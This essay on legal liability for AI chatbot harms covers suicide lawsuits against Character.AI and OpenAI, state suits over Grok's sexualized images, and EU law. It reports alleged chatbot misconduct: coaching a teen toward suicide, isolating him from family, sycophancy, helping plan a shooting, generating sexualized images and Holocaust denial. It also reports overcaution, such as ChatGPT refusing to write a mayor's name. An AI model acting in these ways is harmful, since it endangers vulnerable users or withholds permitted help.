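Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on its companion service, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The First Amendment ruling applied only to that early stage of the case. The judge also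 allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas it expressed. Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury will not decide whether the app caused the boy's death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their 16-year-old son from his family and coached him towards suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. His history makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused his death. The referrals are of limited help to OpenAI because they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected a danger and then continued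 the conversation.

In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a single judge could take charge of them, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Grouping the cases avoids repeated work and conflicting rulings, but it delayed the Raines, who had sued first. The order did not address whether OpenAI was to blame.

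The lawyers who asked for the lawsuits against OpenAI to be grouped argue that ChatGPT's design was dangerous because the chatbot remembered intimate details, acted like a human and showed "heightened sycophancy". If courts accept this argument, OpenAI could have to pay damages for releasing an update without testing it for flattery, as it did in April 2025, when such a test would have cost far less than a dozen lawsuits.

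Other cases are proceeding separately. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths. In Florida, a woman says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the families, announced three more suits.

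Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, and in November Oregon began a $2.035 billion action that accuses the company of endangering children and misleading parents (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026).

Companies have changed their products without waiting for a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, while Garcia's case was still open. Both companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators at the time, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

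### The state lawsuits over Grok

The states' suits over Grok concern images, but their legal theory could also apply to toxic text. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies under state consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead customers. New Mexico followed on December 1 with a complaint that also names Musk, according to Willis (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*. The defendants include xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

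Virginia argues that the companies claimed to have safeguards they did not have or did not enforce. According to the complaint, quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), X promised in January to block edits that put real people in revealing clothes, but users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia also cites Grok's published system prompt, which told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

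New Mexico alleges that the companies ignored repeated warnings from employees, testers and users, failed to check users' ages, and trained Grok on children's photos and personal data from X, according to The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) (the headline omits "New").

| State | Penalty sought per willful violation | Other remedies sought |
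|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $2,500 | A court order against further violations, and surrender of gains |
| Oregon | | Surrender of profits from the tool |
| New Mexico | $5,000 | A permanent court order, and surrender of profits |

Penalties for 8,000 violations at Virginia's rate, or 4,000 at New Mexico's, would equal the cost of a $20 million safeguard. The total penalty will depend on what the courts count as a violation. It could be trivial if they count each misleading announcement once, or enormous if they count every affected customer. Making companies surrender profits would also remove the financial reward for leaving a safeguard out, even if the states can't calculate the harm in dollars.

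*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that SpaceX Super Intelligence called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The company says it adjusts its safeguards as abusers change tactics, and it has sued at least three users. This defense is partly persuasive, because no safeguard stops every determined user. It is a weaker response to Virginia's allegation that Grok's makers declined to use safeguards that most major AI developers had built in. The courts have not yet tested any of these allegations.

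States have some advantages over individual victims when they sue. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over sexualized images of her. The company then sued her in Texas for $75,000, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute in the courts there, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. A state attorney general has not agreed to such terms, can sue on behalf of many people at once and can better afford a long case.

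Under the consumer-protection theory, companies are mostly liable for broken promises, so a company can avoid some of this liability by promising less. One that openly sells a rude chatbot has not deceived anyone who gets rude replies. Musk's claim that Grok was "maximally truth-seeking" may be too vague for a court to call it a lie. But in July 2025 xAI made a specific claim, that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. A state could use the same theory if such a claim turned out to be false.

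### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates how companies develop and document their models. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale threats such as those to public safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

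The act sets no maximum rate of insults or false statements. A code of practice that helps companies comply with it lists four main systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation could cover a chatbot that exploits a user's emotions, but an ordinary racist reply would fit none of the four.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. The largest, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. What counts as illegal depends partly on national law; France, for example, bans Holocaust denial. In November 2025, after Grok repeated a denialist claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz, French prosecutors added its posts to an existing investigation of X,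 a kind of action that most American states could not take.

The Digital Services Act applies more easily to Grok's public replies than to a private conversation in a chatbot app, because lawmakers wrote it for services that spread users' material. It also does not ban text that is rude but legal. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, including the spread of sexualized images. The Commission had fined X €120 million the month before for misleading account badges and poor transparency, not for anything a chatbot wrote. The case that led to that fine took two years, so a company can expect to release several new models before it is fined.

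Neither law is designed to compensate victims. A revised EU directive is due to treat software as a product from December 9, 2026, so people can claim for injuries from defective programs without proving that the maker was careless. It covers medically recognized psychological harm but not insults or damage to reputation.

### Objections to liability

Companies argue that punishing them for a chatbot's words violates free speech. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, and the judge in *Garcia* accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. If a state could punish companies because their chatbots gave unpopular opinions, officials would have power over what millions of people read. This argument is weaker when a plaintiff challenges a feature such as a missing age check, which expresses no opinion. The widow in the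 Florida State University case argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

In April 2026, xAI made a broader version of this argument against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination", unfair treatment by AI in decisions such as hiring. It claimed that the law would force it to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. The claim to be disinterested is hard to accept from a company that told its raters to look out for "woke ideology", but xAI does not need to be neutral to have a case, because the First Amendment also protects speakers with an agenda. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) notes that xAI also objected that the law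 contains no findings that such discrimination occurs.

Liability can also make companies too cautious. Suppose the $20 million safeguard also blocks harmless uses worth $90 million to customers. It then costs society $110 million to prevent $100 million of harm, which is not worthwhile. But if the company would lose only $30 million in sales, its own cost is $50 million, so it would still install the safeguard if it were liable for all the harm. The risk of too much caution is greatest for free chatbots, whose makers earn little from each useful answer.

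Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it had to write his name. OpenAI did not fully explain the block, but may have added it to avoid defaming Hood. The block was effective for that purpose, but it also prevented ChatGPT from saying anything good about him or about anyone else with the same name.

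Another objection is that lawsuits favor large companies. The lawyers in the ChatGPT cases expect to search terabytes of data and question many witnesses. OpenAI can afford that, but a start-up might not survive the expense even if it won. Different rules in 50 states would add to the cost. In *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, the law firm Kelley Drye expects states to keep testing how far they can go while federal guidance remains unclear. One national standard would be cheaper to follow, but companies would also have more to gain from weakening it.

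Liability may even discourage companies from looking for faults. New Mexico is using warnings from xAI's employees and testers against the company, and other companies' lawyers may conclude it is safer not to have such warnings in writing. Google's lawyers were already editing research papers for legal risk in 2020. Lawmakers could counter this by reducing penalties for companies that test their models, publish the results and fix what they find. They would have to check the quality of the tests, or a company could earn the reduction with easy ones.
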